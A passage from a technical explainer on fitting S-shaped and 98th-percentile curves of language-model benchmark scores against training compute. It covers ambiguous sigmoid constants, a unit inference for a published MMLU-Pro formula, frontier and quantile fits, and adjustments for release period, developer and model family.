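| Four-parameter sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

On later models, the sigmoid's loss is 21% lower than the constant's. The steps reduce loss by 20%, so nearly all of the gain comes from letting the score depend on compute, and very little from the exact shape of the curve. The spline and the steps do slightly better than the sigmoid on the period used to fit them, but on the next period the spline's lead is only 0.01 and the steps do worse than the sigmoid. The published averages have no margins of error, and the 0.2% gap between the spline and the sigmoid is too small to rank them. The sigmoid is a sensible default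 because it does as well with only four parameters.

All four curves look worse in the last column. The share of models below a curve can exceed 98% by at most two points, so the sigmoid's average miss of 2.2 points means that in some parts of the data more than 4% of later models scored above it, instead of the intended 2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only at levels of compute that both periods covered. This keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't show which shape would best predict the score of a model with ten times the compute of any earlier one. For such a model, the step function would repeat the last bin's score, while the sigmoid would keep rising towards its estimated ceiling. On a smaller set of commercial models with known compute, the sigmoid and the spline were again similar for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA.

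Mertens and colleagues tested whether the symmetry of the ordinary sigmoid matters by repeating their MMLU-Pro analysis with v = 0.7 and v = 1.2. The shares of score variation attributed to compute, shared progress and developers were very similar, and their account of what drove progress at the top stayed much the same. They print the transformation without a logarithm, but the formula in the table above includes one because the logarithm is needed to give the ordinary sigmoid at v = 1.

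Both variants are only mildly asymmetric. They are steepest at scores of about 47% and 52%, compared with 50% for an ordinary sigmoid. The test shows that the results don't depend on exact symmetry, but a benchmark whose scores rise quickly to 70% and then slowly would need a much more asymmetric curve. Mertens and colleagues say they chose the two values of v instead of fitting them because their data weren't sufficient to estimate all the constants together.

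### Why floor, ceiling and slope blur together

The four constants of a sigmoid affect different parts of the S, and a dataset that covers only one part can't separate them. In the lower part, σ(t) is almost equal to e^t, so the formula becomes

score ≈ y0 + L·e^a·e^(bz)

L and a appear only in the product L·e^a, so halving the ceiling L and raising a by ln 2 (about 0.69) gives nearly the same curve. The table compares two such curves, each with a floor of zero and a slope of 1 per tenfold increase in compute. Compute is measured relative to that of a model that scores 10% on the first curve.

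| Relative compute | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 45.1% | 31.1% |
| 1,000 | 69.1% | 40.8% |

If the largest model in the data scores 10%, the curves differ by at most one point within the range of the data, far less than the usual scatter between models with the same compute. With 1,000 times more compute, they differ by 28 points. The first three rows are not enough to choose between the curves with any fitting method.

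In the middle of the S, the curve is almost straight:

score ≈ y0 + L/2 + (L/4)·(a + bz)

If all the models score near the midpoint of the sigmoid, the curve through them is almost a straight line. The data then determine only the line's height and its steepness, L·b/4, which isn't enough to determine four constants. For example, a curve from 0% to 100% with b = 1 and a curve from 25% to 75% with b = 2 both rise by 25 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint. At about three times the midpoint's compute, they predict 62.2% and 61.6%, but at 100 times, they predict 88% and 74%. If all the models score near the top, σ is close to 1 for each of them, so the data determine the ceiling, y0 + L, but not the floor, y0.

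The estimated slope also depends on the floor. Scores that rise gently from 10% to 20% can often be fitted with either a floor of zero and a shallow slope or a floor of 8% and a much steeper slope. So slopes from four-parameter and two-parameter fits aren't directly comparable, even for the same models.

The two-parameter sigmoid avoids the ambiguity by fixing the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100% after chance correction. If either value is wrong, the error distorts the fitted slope. Suppose that faulty answer keys limit even a perfect model to 90%. Going from 45% to 85% is then a gain of 2.83 in log-odds measured against the real ceiling, but only 1.94 under the ordinary formula, which assumes a ceiling of 100%. The fitted slope over this range will be about a third too shallow.

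Zhang and colleagues keep the four constants but add a small penalty that stabilizes the calculation when the data barely determine the constants. The size of the penalty made little difference until they raised it to 0.1, 100 times its usual value, which made the predictions worse.

They also use the curve's sensitivity to each constant to decide which models to test. They start with models at the lowest and highest compute and up to two near the midpoint of an initial curve. They then add the models that most reduce the curve's uncertainty relative to the cost of testing them, while keeping the bins balanced. This recovered nearly the same curves at about 20% of the cost of testing every model, and 5% was enough for GPQA and MUSR.

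### Accurate predictions from unreliable constants

A fit can predict well even when its constants are far from the true ones. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) studied this problem in controlled scaling-law experiments. It used about 1,000 training runs of language models, and about 1,000 of models that match images with text, to train a program that estimates the loss of any other run. The researchers could then test many ways of planning experiments without new training runs.

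For language models, the researchers compared four ways of choosing the runs and two formulas for the loss. The formulas were a simple power law in compute and the Chinchilla formula, whose five constants include the loss floor. Each method could use runs of up to 10^19 FLOP and had to predict the lowest loss achievable with 20 times as much compute.

No combination was best in every setting. The Chinchilla formula predicted the loss better overall, which the researchers attribute to its flexibility and its floor on the loss. But when they chose runs with a search that concentrates on promising settings, the power law was more accurate for language models. The Chinchilla formula was also less reliable for choosing the best model size, which depends on the ratio of particular constants, because several sets of constants fit the losses about equally well but imply different sizes. A power law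 fitted directly to the best sizes at each level of compute worked better if the runs had been chosen to find those sizes.

*ScAn-Bench* doesn't settle which curve to use for benchmark scores. It extrapolated only the pretraining loss, because scores behave less predictably, and its language models had at most a billion parameters. Its "true" losses also came from a trained program, which accounted for 77% of the variation in the losses of language models it hadn't seen. Still, a four-parameter sigmoid can likewise predict scores accurately within its data yet estimate the ceiling poorly. This problem may be harder to fix in a pooled fit, because the researcher can use only the models that developers have released.

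### A trap with units

Even well-estimated constants are useless to someone who doesn't know the units. Mertens and colleagues print their non-linear least-squares curve for MMLU-Pro as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.4400164·log(FLOPs) − 6.736996)))

Taken literally, the formula gives absurd results. Llama 2 70B used 10^23.9 FLOP and has a corrected score of 30.2%, but the formula predicts 97.8% with a base-10 logarithm and practically 100% with a natural one. The curve reaches 50% where the logarithm equals 6.736996/0.4400164, or 15.31. That is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP if the logarithm is base 10 and 4.5 million FLOP if it is natural, while training runs for models of this kind use around 10^24 FLOP.

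The numbers make sense if the formula uses a natural logarithm and counts compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. The midpoint is then 4.5 million × 10^18, or about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the formula gives Llama 2 70B a score of 31.9%. Mertens and colleagues don't state the unit, so this is an inference from the numbers. A base-10 logarithm with units of 10^9 FLOP is also possible.

| Logarithm | Unit of compute | FLOP at a score of 50% | Slope per tenfold increase | Score for Llama 2 70B (actual: 30.2%) |
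|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 | 1 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^15 | 0.44 | 97.8% |
| Natural | 1 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^6 | 1.01 | almost 100% |
| Base 10 | 10^9 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0.44 | 45.5% |
| Natural | 10^18 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^24 | 1.01 | 31.9% |

For GPT-4.5, the 10^9 FLOP reading predicts 81% and the 10^18 reading predicts 95%, against an actual score of 84.6%. The 10^9 reading is closer, but the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess, and two other clues favor 10^18. Mertens and colleagues print their matching curve for MATH Level 5 with "ln", the usual symbol for a natural logarithm. The 10^9 reading, which uses base-10 logarithms, would also give a typical model 22% at 10^21.4 FLOP, yet among the major developers the smallest model to reach even 15% used that much.

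Changing the unit of compute changes only a, while changing the base of the logarithm multiplies b. Since ln C = 2.303·log10 C, the slope of 0.44 becomes 0.44 × 2.303, or about 1.01 per tenfold increase. Measuring compute in single FLOP lowers a by 0.44 × ln(10^18), or 18.24. On the most likely reading, the curve is therefore

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.01·log10 C − 24.97

This slope is steeper than the 0.79 from the main regression. The two fits weight the models differently, and only the regression adjusts for release period and developer, so we can't tell from the gap how much each difference matters. Overlooking the change of logarithm base would make the curve for the raw data seem only about half as steep as the adjusted one.

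## Fitting the average model or the best models

Mertens and colleagues' curves for MMLU-Pro run through the middle of the data points, so they estimate the score of a typical model with a given amount of compute. A developer about to use that compute may care more about how high a good model can score. Curves fitted to the same kind of data can estimate either score, but the two estimates can be far apart. For MMLU-Pro at 10^24 FLOP, a curve through the middle of one set of models gives about 40%, while a curve along the top of a larger set gives 56%.

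### A curve through the middle

A least-squares fit treats errors above and below the curve alike, so the curve follows the average model. The spread of the residuals shows how far good models rise above it. Mertens and colleagues measured this spread for ten major developers. After adjusting for developer and release period, they found that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as effectively as a model at the 10th.

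At their slope of 0.79, a 41-fold difference in compute corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. If the residuals follow a bell curve, the 98th percentile is then about 1.02 above the median. Where the mean fit gives 30%, about one model in 50 from an average developer would score above 54%. Adding 1.02 to the constant a turns the mean curve into a rough upper curve. This assumes that the spread in log-odds is the same at every level of compute.

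Evaluation errors also pull a mean fit down. In the data that Pimpale and colleagues took from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores 1% on MATH Level 5, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B-Instruct scores 38% with less than half the compute. The drop is more likely due to a problem with reading or marking the answers than to a real loss of skill. In log-odds, the two scores are −4.60 and −0.49, so the bad result would sharply lower the high-compute end of the fitted line. Such errors nearly always lower scores, so they mostly don't affect a curve fitted to the best models.

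### A curve through the record holders

Pimpale and colleagues focus on the best models because these determine which tasks AI can automate at a given time and are the most likely to bring new risks. They fit an ordinary two-parameter sigmoid only to models on the frontier. A model is on the frontier if no model with less compute scored higher.

The rule for choosing the best models keeps each model that scores at least as high as every model trained with less compute. Applying it by hand to the published data for 38 models leaves 11 for MMLU-Pro.

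| Model | Compute (6·N·D, FLOP) | Raw MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly v2 12B | 2.2 × 10^22 | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 × 10^22 | 25% |
| OpenChat 3.5 (two versions) | 8.4 × 10^22 | 32%, 33% |
| Phi-3-mini (two versions) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 37%, 40% |
| Phi-3-small | 2.1 × 10^23 | 45% |
| Phi-3-medium | 4.1 × 10^23 | 47% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 2.0 × 10^24 | 48% |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10^24 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | 56% |

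Both versions of Phi-3-mini are on the list because they have the same compute. Pimpale and colleagues rank models by scaled compute, so some of the small models on their list are different.

A straight line in log-odds fitted to all 38 models has a slope of 0.67 per tenfold increase in compute and predicts a score of 40% at 10^24 FLOP. A line fitted to only the 11 frontier models has the same slope but predicts 48%. It is 0.32 higher in log-odds, equivalent to about three times the compute. This line is still an average of the frontier models, so some of them score above it. It predicts 36% for Phi-3-small, nine points below the actual score.

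The rule always puts the model trained with the least compute on the frontier, however low its score, because no other model used less compute. Here that model is Dolly, which scored 11%, barely better than guessing among ten options. Without Dolly, the slope of the frontier line falls from 0.67 to 0.49.

At higher compute, one strong model can exclude many others. Because Phi-3-medium scores 47%, the rule excludes all nine models between its compute and that of Qwen1.5-110B, leaving the fit with no data over a fivefold range of compute. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models are few almost by definition, which should make their forecasts very uncertain. A high R² is not reassuring, because the rule has already removed most of the scatter.

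### A curve that 98% of models fall below

Quantile regression uses every model but weights errors above and below the fitted curve differently. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced it in economics in 1978. Zhang and colleagues use it to estimate the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute fall below, and they call the result a capability boundary.

Let r be a model's score minus the score on the curve. The pinball loss for the 98th percentile is

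- 0.98·r if the model is above the curve
- 0.02·|r| if the model is below it

Suppose the curve predicts 50% at some level of compute, and two models there score 60% and 40%. The first model's loss is 0.098 and the second's is 0.002. Raising the curve by one point cuts the first loss by 0.0098 and adds 0.0002 to the second, so the higher-scoring model has 49 times as much influence on the fit. With least squares, the two models would have equal and opposite influence, and the curve would stay at 50%.

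With the pinball loss, the curve rises until there are 49 models below it for each one above, since 49 × 0.02 = 0.98. This puts it at the 98th percentile. A model's pull on the curve doesn't depend on distance, so a model 40 points above pulls as hard as one that is 1 point above. With least squares, it would pull 40 times as hard.

The pinball loss has a sharp corner at r = 0, which is awkward for software that improves a fit in small steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimize a smoothed version:

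loss(r) = (1/κ)·ln(1 + e^(κr)) − 0.02·r

The constant κ sets how closely the smoothed loss follows the corner. The paper uses κ = 50, with scores measured from 0 to 1, and describes the affected band around the fitted curve as narrow, but it is wide enough to matter. With the smoothing, each model's pull on the fitted curve is σ(κr) − 0.02, where a positive number means upwards.

| Model's position relative to the curve | Pull with the sharp loss | Pull with the smoothed loss |
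|---|---|---|
| 10 points above | +0.98 | +0.97 |
| 1 point above | +0.98 | +0.60 |
| 1 point below | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| 5 points below | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| 10 points below | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| 20 points below | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Any model less than 7.8 points below the curve now pushes it up instead of down. The curve therefore settles somewhat above the true 98th percentile, and the error is largest on benchmarks where scores are close together. On GPQA, for example, all 51 leaderboard models that Pimpale and colleagues list score between 23% and 38%. Zhang and colleagues checked their GPQA curves against the models used to fit them, divided into 18 groups by period and compute. In 17 groups, no model was above the curve. The smoothing probably explains much of this, although small groups would often have no model above the curve anyway.

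### Why not fit the maximum?

Zhang and colleagues reject using the best score at each level of compute to estimate how high scores can go, because a maximum grows with the number of attempts even if nothing else changes. In their last period, from January to March 2025, the leaderboard had 197 models based on Llama-3-8B. In two other periods, it had only 12 and 14 models based on Llama-3.1-70B. If the scores of each base model's versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 12 versions will typically be about 16 points above the average, and the best of 197 about 27 points above. A curve fitted to the maximums would then include 11 points for the smaller model that come only from the extra attempts.

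A single odd model can also set the maximum. Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, scores 0.48 on MATH Level 5 and 0.83 on BBH. The next best scores among versions of the same base model are 0.08 and 0.36. Zhang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they point out that several teams usually reproduce a real improvement in method, while an isolated high score can come from training on the test questions or tailoring the model to the benchmark.

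The pinball loss limits this model's effect on the fit, because the model pulls no harder at 0.48 than it would at 0.09 if the curve were at 0.08. But a percentile resists an outlier only if there are enough other models. The leaderboard had 22 versions of Llama-3.2-1B in one period and 25 in the next. With 25 versions, the 24 ordinary ones pull down with a combined strength of 0.48, which is less than the outlier's upward pull of 0.98, so the 98th percentile of this group alone would be its maximum. Other models with similar amounts of compute keep the curve lower, because a sigmoid can't jump up for one base model and come back down for the next.

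Researchers can also check a percentile curve against the share of later models that score above it, whereas a curve through maximums doesn't imply any particular share.

### Attainable scores at 10^24 FLOP

Zhang and colleagues fitted one curve per benchmark to all periods together and read off its value at 10^24 FLOP. Two models in Pimpale and colleagues' data were trained with slightly less compute and show how far ordinary releases can fall short. Llama 2 70B Chat, from 2023, was trained with 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 2024, with 7.2 × 10^23.

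| Benchmark | Attainable at 10^24 FLOP | Llama 2 70B Chat | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.828 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| BBH | 0.700 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.563 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.539 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| MUSR | 0.535 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| GPQA | 0.424 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The newer Llama comes within four points of the attainable score on IFEval, but is 35 points short on MATH Level 5. These are raw scores, so the GPQA figure of 0.424 includes the 0.25 that a model would get by guessing.

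In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction*, an unsigned rerun of the data, replacing the 98th percentile with the median lowered the six estimates by 19 points on average, so the gap between a typical model and a top one is large even when the method and the data are the same. Raising the smoothing parameter κ from 50 to 200 moved at least one estimate by 3.3 points.

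### Does the curve show what compute buys?

The curve is defined so that 98% of models score below it, yet in a summary for general readers Zhang and colleagues describe it as the best performance "reliably achievable" at a given compute budget. A new model drawn at random from the same population would have a 2% chance of beating the curve. A developer would need to train 35 such models for an even chance that at least one beats it, and 114 for a 90% chance.

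Many leaderboard entries are hobbyists' experiments, so a skilled team is not a random draw from the leaderboard. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a reasonably competitive training process with some tuning. The curve is a sensible target for a team with such a process, but we can't tell from the data how often skilled teams reach it, because the leaderboard doesn't separate them from everyone else.

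The curve also depends on which models people submit. If many people upload weak versions of a base model, the 98th percentile of its scores falls even though the best versions are as good as before. With 100 versions, the 98th percentile lies near the second or third best, but after another 100 poor ones arrive, it lies near the fourth or fifth best. Zhang and colleagues warn that the true limit could be above their curve if a family of models with few entries consistently scores higher for its compute.

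Uneven interest in the base models is harder to deal with. Llama-3-8B had between 113 and 197 versions in each period, while many other base models had between 10 and 30. The largest base models, with about 70 billion parameters, never had more than 26. With fewer than 50 versions, the 98th percentile of a group is its best model, so at the high-compute end the result again depends on the number of attempts. In the bell-curve example, the best of 12 versions is typically 16 points above the average, but the true 98th percentile is about 20.5 points above. The curve is therefore probably too low for large models and understates the value of extra compute.

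The curve also leaves out the computation, data and effort used in post-training. These amounts differed across the 197 versions of Llama-3-8B, and the graph doesn't show the total used to find the best one.

Zhang and colleagues do have evidence that compute predicts top scores better than individual models' scores. They ordered the official base models by compute and found that the next larger model scored lower in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark. For the top scores of post-trained models, this happened in only 5% or 6% of cases. They conclude that compute predicts a model's potential much more reliably than its score before post-training.

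Part of that contrast is statistical, however. A base model has one score, which a poor prompt format or a weak recipe can lower. A top score is the best of many versions, so a few bad results don't affect it. To separate the two effects, a researcher could draw the same number of versions at random from every base model, say 12, and compare the best of each group. If those scores still rose steadily with compute, the number of attempts could not be the reason.

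## Allowing for release date, developer and model family

The curves so far predict scores from compute alone. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 14 points higher on MMLU-Pro than the older Llama 2 70B Chat, with slightly less training compute, and Microsoft's Phi-3-small scores higher still with less than a third as much. Release date and developer help explain such gaps, and leaving them out of the fit can distort its slope.

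### Why the same compute gives different scores

Over time, developers have improved network design, the method for adjusting the network's parameters, the training data, and the division of compute between parameters and tokens. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured some of these improvements by training small language models, changing one component at a time, and recording how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual reductions gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9, because the improvements overlap.

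Some improvements also reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scales. To reach an easy loss target, an LSTM, an older type of network, needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To reach a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so applying these results to large models requires a long extrapolation.

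An improvement like this makes it hard to separate the effects of time and compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. If an improvement saves more as compute grows, its measured value will rise every year even if nobody invents anything new. They also cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that a well-known estimate of 22,000-fold progress in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 may be about ten times too high, partly because compute and measured efficiency are correlated.

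Developers also use different training methods in the same year. Some, for example, train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Few publish enough detail for outsiders to measure the advantage from each method separately, so regressions usually include a single term for each developer.

### How leaving out the release date biases the slope

Suppose that compute has a true slope of b, and that later models have log-odds higher by δ at any given level of compute. A linear regression on compute alone gives, on average,

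pooled slope = b + δ·s

where s is the rise in the share of later models for each tenfold increase in compute. The table shows this for sets of four invented models, two early and two later, with b = 0.8 and δ = 0.7.

| Compute of the early models (FLOP) | Compute of the later models (FLOP) | s | Pooled slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22, 10^23 | 10^24, 10^25 | 0.4 | 1.08 |
| 10^23, 10^24 | 10^23, 10^24 | 0 | 0.80 |
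| 10^23, 10^24 | 10^22, 10^23 | −0.5 | 0.45 |

The slope comes out too steep when the later models are larger and too shallow when they are smaller. The same formula applies to developers if δ is a developer's advantage and s is the rise in its share of models.

### The regression with period and developer terms

Mertens and colleagues add terms for both to the straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log10 C + δ_t + ν_j + ε

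Here p is a model's chance-corrected MMLU-Pro score, δ_t is the effect of its release period, ν_j is the effect of its developer, and ε is the residual. There are three release periods of roughly equal length, and δ is zero for the first, which runs from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. Each of the ten major developers has its own ν. The other developers are grouped by average compute into small, medium and large, and ν is zero for the small ones.

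The published coefficients can be used to calculate the regression's prediction for a particular model. The constant is −21.10, the slope is 0.789, and Meta's effect is 0.535. Llama 2 70B falls in the first period and used 10^23.9 FLOP, so its predicted log-odds are −21.10 + 0.789 × 23.9 + 0.535, or about −1.71. This corresponds to a score of 15%, about half the actual 30.2%. In log-odds, the actual score is 0.87 above the prediction, and this difference is ε.

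### Converting an effect into a compute factor

An effect of 0.69 in log-odds is hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert each effect into a compute factor, M. This is the number by which a developer without the advantage would have to multiply its compute to get the same score:

b·log10 C + δ = b·log10(M·C)

Since log10(M·C) = log10 M + log10 C, the terms in C cancel, leaving δ = b·log10 M. Therefore

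M = 10^(δ/b)

The effect for the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so a model from the first period would have needed about 7.5 times the compute to match a model from the last one. The same calculation gives a factor of about 60 for Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407, and 2.3 for DeepSeek, whose effect is 0.282.

| Effect | Log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
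|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2024 | 0.702 | 0.182 | 7.8 |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | 0.692 | 0.128 | 7.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01-AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Qwen | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The two later periods have almost the same effect. By these estimates, all the shared progress came between the first period and the second, and none in the nine months after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the effects are 0.152 and 0.307, which correspond to factors of 1.5 and 2.2 at that group's slope of 0.885. Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 7.5-fold figure therefore depends heavily on the many models from smaller developers.

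Errors in the compute estimates affect the developer effects. The probable undercount of Minitron 4B's compute raises Nvidia's factor, and the probable overcount for DeepSeek-V3 lowers DeepSeek's. Mertens and colleagues also seem to credit a volunteer's version of Llama to the volunteer. If so, the baseline group of "small developers" includes many models that Meta or Qwen pretrained, and Meta's factor of 4.8 would partly compare Meta's own releases with other people's modifications of them.

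The slope is in the exponent, so uncertainty about it greatly affects the factors. With the effect held at 0.692, the factor falls from nearly 50 to about 4 as the slope rises from 0.41 to 1.17, the two ends of its 95% range. If errors in compute have flattened the slope, the factors are too large. Threefold errors would imply a slope of 1.05, which would lower the period factor from 7.5 to 4.6 and Microsoft's from about 60 to 22. These numbers only indicate how sensitive the conversion is, because a full refit would change the effects too.

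A model's own residual can be converted into a compute factor in the same way. The 0.87 for Llama 2 70B corresponds to a factor of about 13. GPT-4.5 scores 0.47 below its prediction, as if OpenAI had used only a quarter of the 10^27.6 FLOP listed in the data. The model may have been inefficient for its size, or the outside estimate of its compute may have been four times too high.

The factors also depend on the benchmark. For MATH Level 5, the shared progress is equivalent to 11 times the compute rather than 7.5 times, and the gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles grows from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately trained their models to do better at mathematics. A factor of 60 on MMLU-Pro therefore doesn't mean Microsoft trains models 60 times more efficiently in general.

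Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth monthly trend barely changes the developer factors. This suggests that the choice of dates matters little, but it doesn't address the errors in compute or the composition of the baseline group.

### Why the estimated slopes differ

Five slopes for MMLU-Pro come from the same study. The last column shows what each slope implies for a model that scores 30% if its developer increases the model's training compute tenfold and changes nothing else.

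| Models | Terms for period and developer | Slope per tenfold increase | Standard error | Score after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | No | about 1.01 | not given | 54% |
| All 809 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.19 | 49% |
| 122 from major developers | Yes | 0.89 | 0.14 | 51% |
| Major developers, 61 with less compute | Yes | 1.10 | 0.24 | 56% |
| Major developers, 61 with more compute | Yes | 0.47 | 0.12 | 41% |

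The fall in slope from 1.01 to 0.79 may not all be bias that the extra terms remove, because the first slope comes from a different fitting method, non-linear least squares on the scores, and its units are inferred. The bias formula suggests that release dates alone can't explain the gap. With a period effect of about 0.7, the share of later models would have to rise by 31 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Over the three tenfold increases between the 5th and 95th percentiles of compute, it would go from almost zero to almost 100%, but the data include plenty of small recent models. Developer effects and the change of method must account for some of the gap. A linear regression on log-odds without the extra terms would show how much those terms contribute.

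The gap between 1.10 and 0.47 matters more for forecasting, because the next leading model will be at the high end. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.27, so the gap is 2.4 standard errors. However, these standard errors are less reliable than usual, because each half includes models from at most ten developers.

Extra compute may really add less to the log-odds of large models than to those of small ones. A ceiling below 100% would also flatten the line at the top, but only for the few models that score near that ceiling.

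Errors in the compute estimates could also produce the gap. To reduce a true slope of 1.10 to 0.47 on their own, they would have to be about 1.16 times as large as the true spread of compute in that half, after adjustment for period and developer. Threefold errors are enough if that spread is 0.4 decades, but they would have to be more than eightfold if it is 0.8 decades. Errors that large are possible for outside estimates and for mixture-of-experts models, but unlikely for a typical open model with published token counts.

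When Mertens and colleagues leave out the 16 models with LifeArchitect estimates, the contribution they report for scaling still implies a slope of about 0.8. But that rerun covers the full sample, and most of those models used much less compute than the leading ones. A better test would be to refit the larger half using only models with published token counts and active parameters. Until someone does this, a forecaster should treat a slope of 0.47 as a serious possibility for large models.

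### Whether the slope has changed over time

Using a compute factor means assuming that progress shifts the whole line up without changing its slope. Mertens and colleagues checked this by letting the slope differ between periods. It was 0.64 in the first period, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, but neither increase was statistically significant. The slope rose by 0.16 from the first period to the third, with a standard error of 0.19, so the data are consistent with a change anywhere from about −0.2 to about +0.5.

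If the increase is real, there is no single compute factor for a period. When the slope rises from b1 to b2, and the constant from a1 to a2, the factor at compute C is

log10 M = (a2 − a1 + (b2 − b1)·log10 C) / b1

With b1 = 0.64 and an increase of 0.16, the factor grows about 1.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Larger models would then have gained more from recent progress than smaller ones, as in the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers.

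Zhang and colleagues found a much bigger change when they used parameter count instead of compute. They modeled the log-odds of the 98th-percentile score as a line in the logarithm of model size, and let its slope change in March 2025, when the leaderboard closed. The slope rose from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues' data end just before this change, so the two results don't conflict. But the published estimates have no margins of error, and a slope of exactly zero for early MMLU-Pro scores looks more like a fitting problem than a fact about early models. Newer large models may also have been trained on more tokens, in which case some of the apparent effect of size would be due to the extra training data.

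### Families that convert compute into capability at different rates

A developer can use different recipes for different models, so Ruan and colleagues group models by family. A family is a set of models with similar recipes but different sizes, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers relate compute to a few general capability scores instead of to each benchmark separately.

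The capability scores come from a principal component analysis of a table with a row for each of 77 base models and a column for each of eight benchmarks. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, from 0.08 for TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) to 0.55 for GSM8K (school mathematics). It accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three components together account for about 97%.

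Let S be a model's three capability scores. The model has three equations:

B_i ≈ γ_i·S

S ≈ θ_f·log10 C + ν_f

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ w·S + k

B_i is the model's score on standard benchmark i, and γ_i contains that benchmark's weights. The second equation describes how family f converts compute into capability, with a rate θ_f and a starting level ν_f for each of the three scores. The third predicts the score p on another benchmark from S, using weights w and a constant k that are the same for all families. A product such as w·S means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

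Putting the second equation into the third gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ (w·θ_f)·log10 C + (w·ν_f + k)

Each family therefore has its own sigmoid, with slope b_f = w·θ_f and constant a_f = w·ν_f + k. Mertens and colleagues' regression lets the constant, but not the slope, vary by developer.

In each of the twelve model families that Ruan and colleagues plot, the first capability score rises almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9). The slopes range from 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models to 0.58 for Code Llama. Llama 2's line is 0.52x − 0.92, where x is the log10 of compute in units of 10^21 FLOP, and the line for the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon is 0.29x − 0.44. These lines give similar scores at 10^23 FLOP, 0.12 for Llama 2 and 0.14 for Falcon, but at 10^24 FLOP they give 0.64 for Llama 2 and only 0.43 for Falcon.

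To compare families, the researchers ask how much compute a reference family would need to match a given model:

log10(equivalent compute) = (w·S + k − a_f) / b_f

where a_f and b_f belong to the reference family, Llama 2. Applying the same idea to the first capability score alone, a Falcon model with 10^24 FLOP matches a Llama 2 model with about 4 × 10^23, while at 10^23 FLOP the two families need nearly the same compute. So the compute factor between two families can itself depend on compute.

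However, differences in θ_f don't reflect efficiency alone. The capability scores are weighted sums of ordinary benchmark scores, not of log-odds, and the bottom of an S-curve is nearly flat. The families with the shallowest slopes, including OPT, BLOOM and Pythia, are mostly weak models, so part of the gap between 0.13 and 0.52 may come from where on the curve each family lies. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't allow for differences in efficiency between models within a family, or for test questions that leaked into training data.

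### Shared slopes and separate starting levels

A separate slope for each family is hard to estimate from a handful of models. The three Llama 2 sizes span one decade of compute. If models of the same family scatter around their line by 0.3 in log-odds, a slope fitted to these three would have a standard error of about 0.41, half the size of the slope. With only the two smaller models, the standard error would be about 1.6.

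Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, take a middle path. They also assume that a few underlying skills determine all the benchmark scores, but each skill responds to compute in the same way in every family:

skill = α_f + β1·log N + β2·log D + β3·log N·log D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Only α_f, the family's efficiency, differs between families, so a single model is enough to estimate it for a new family. This approach resembles the regression with developer terms, but it keeps N and D separate instead of combining them into one compute figure, so two models with the same FLOP can have different predicted skills. In fits to twelve leaderboard benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while basic knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens.

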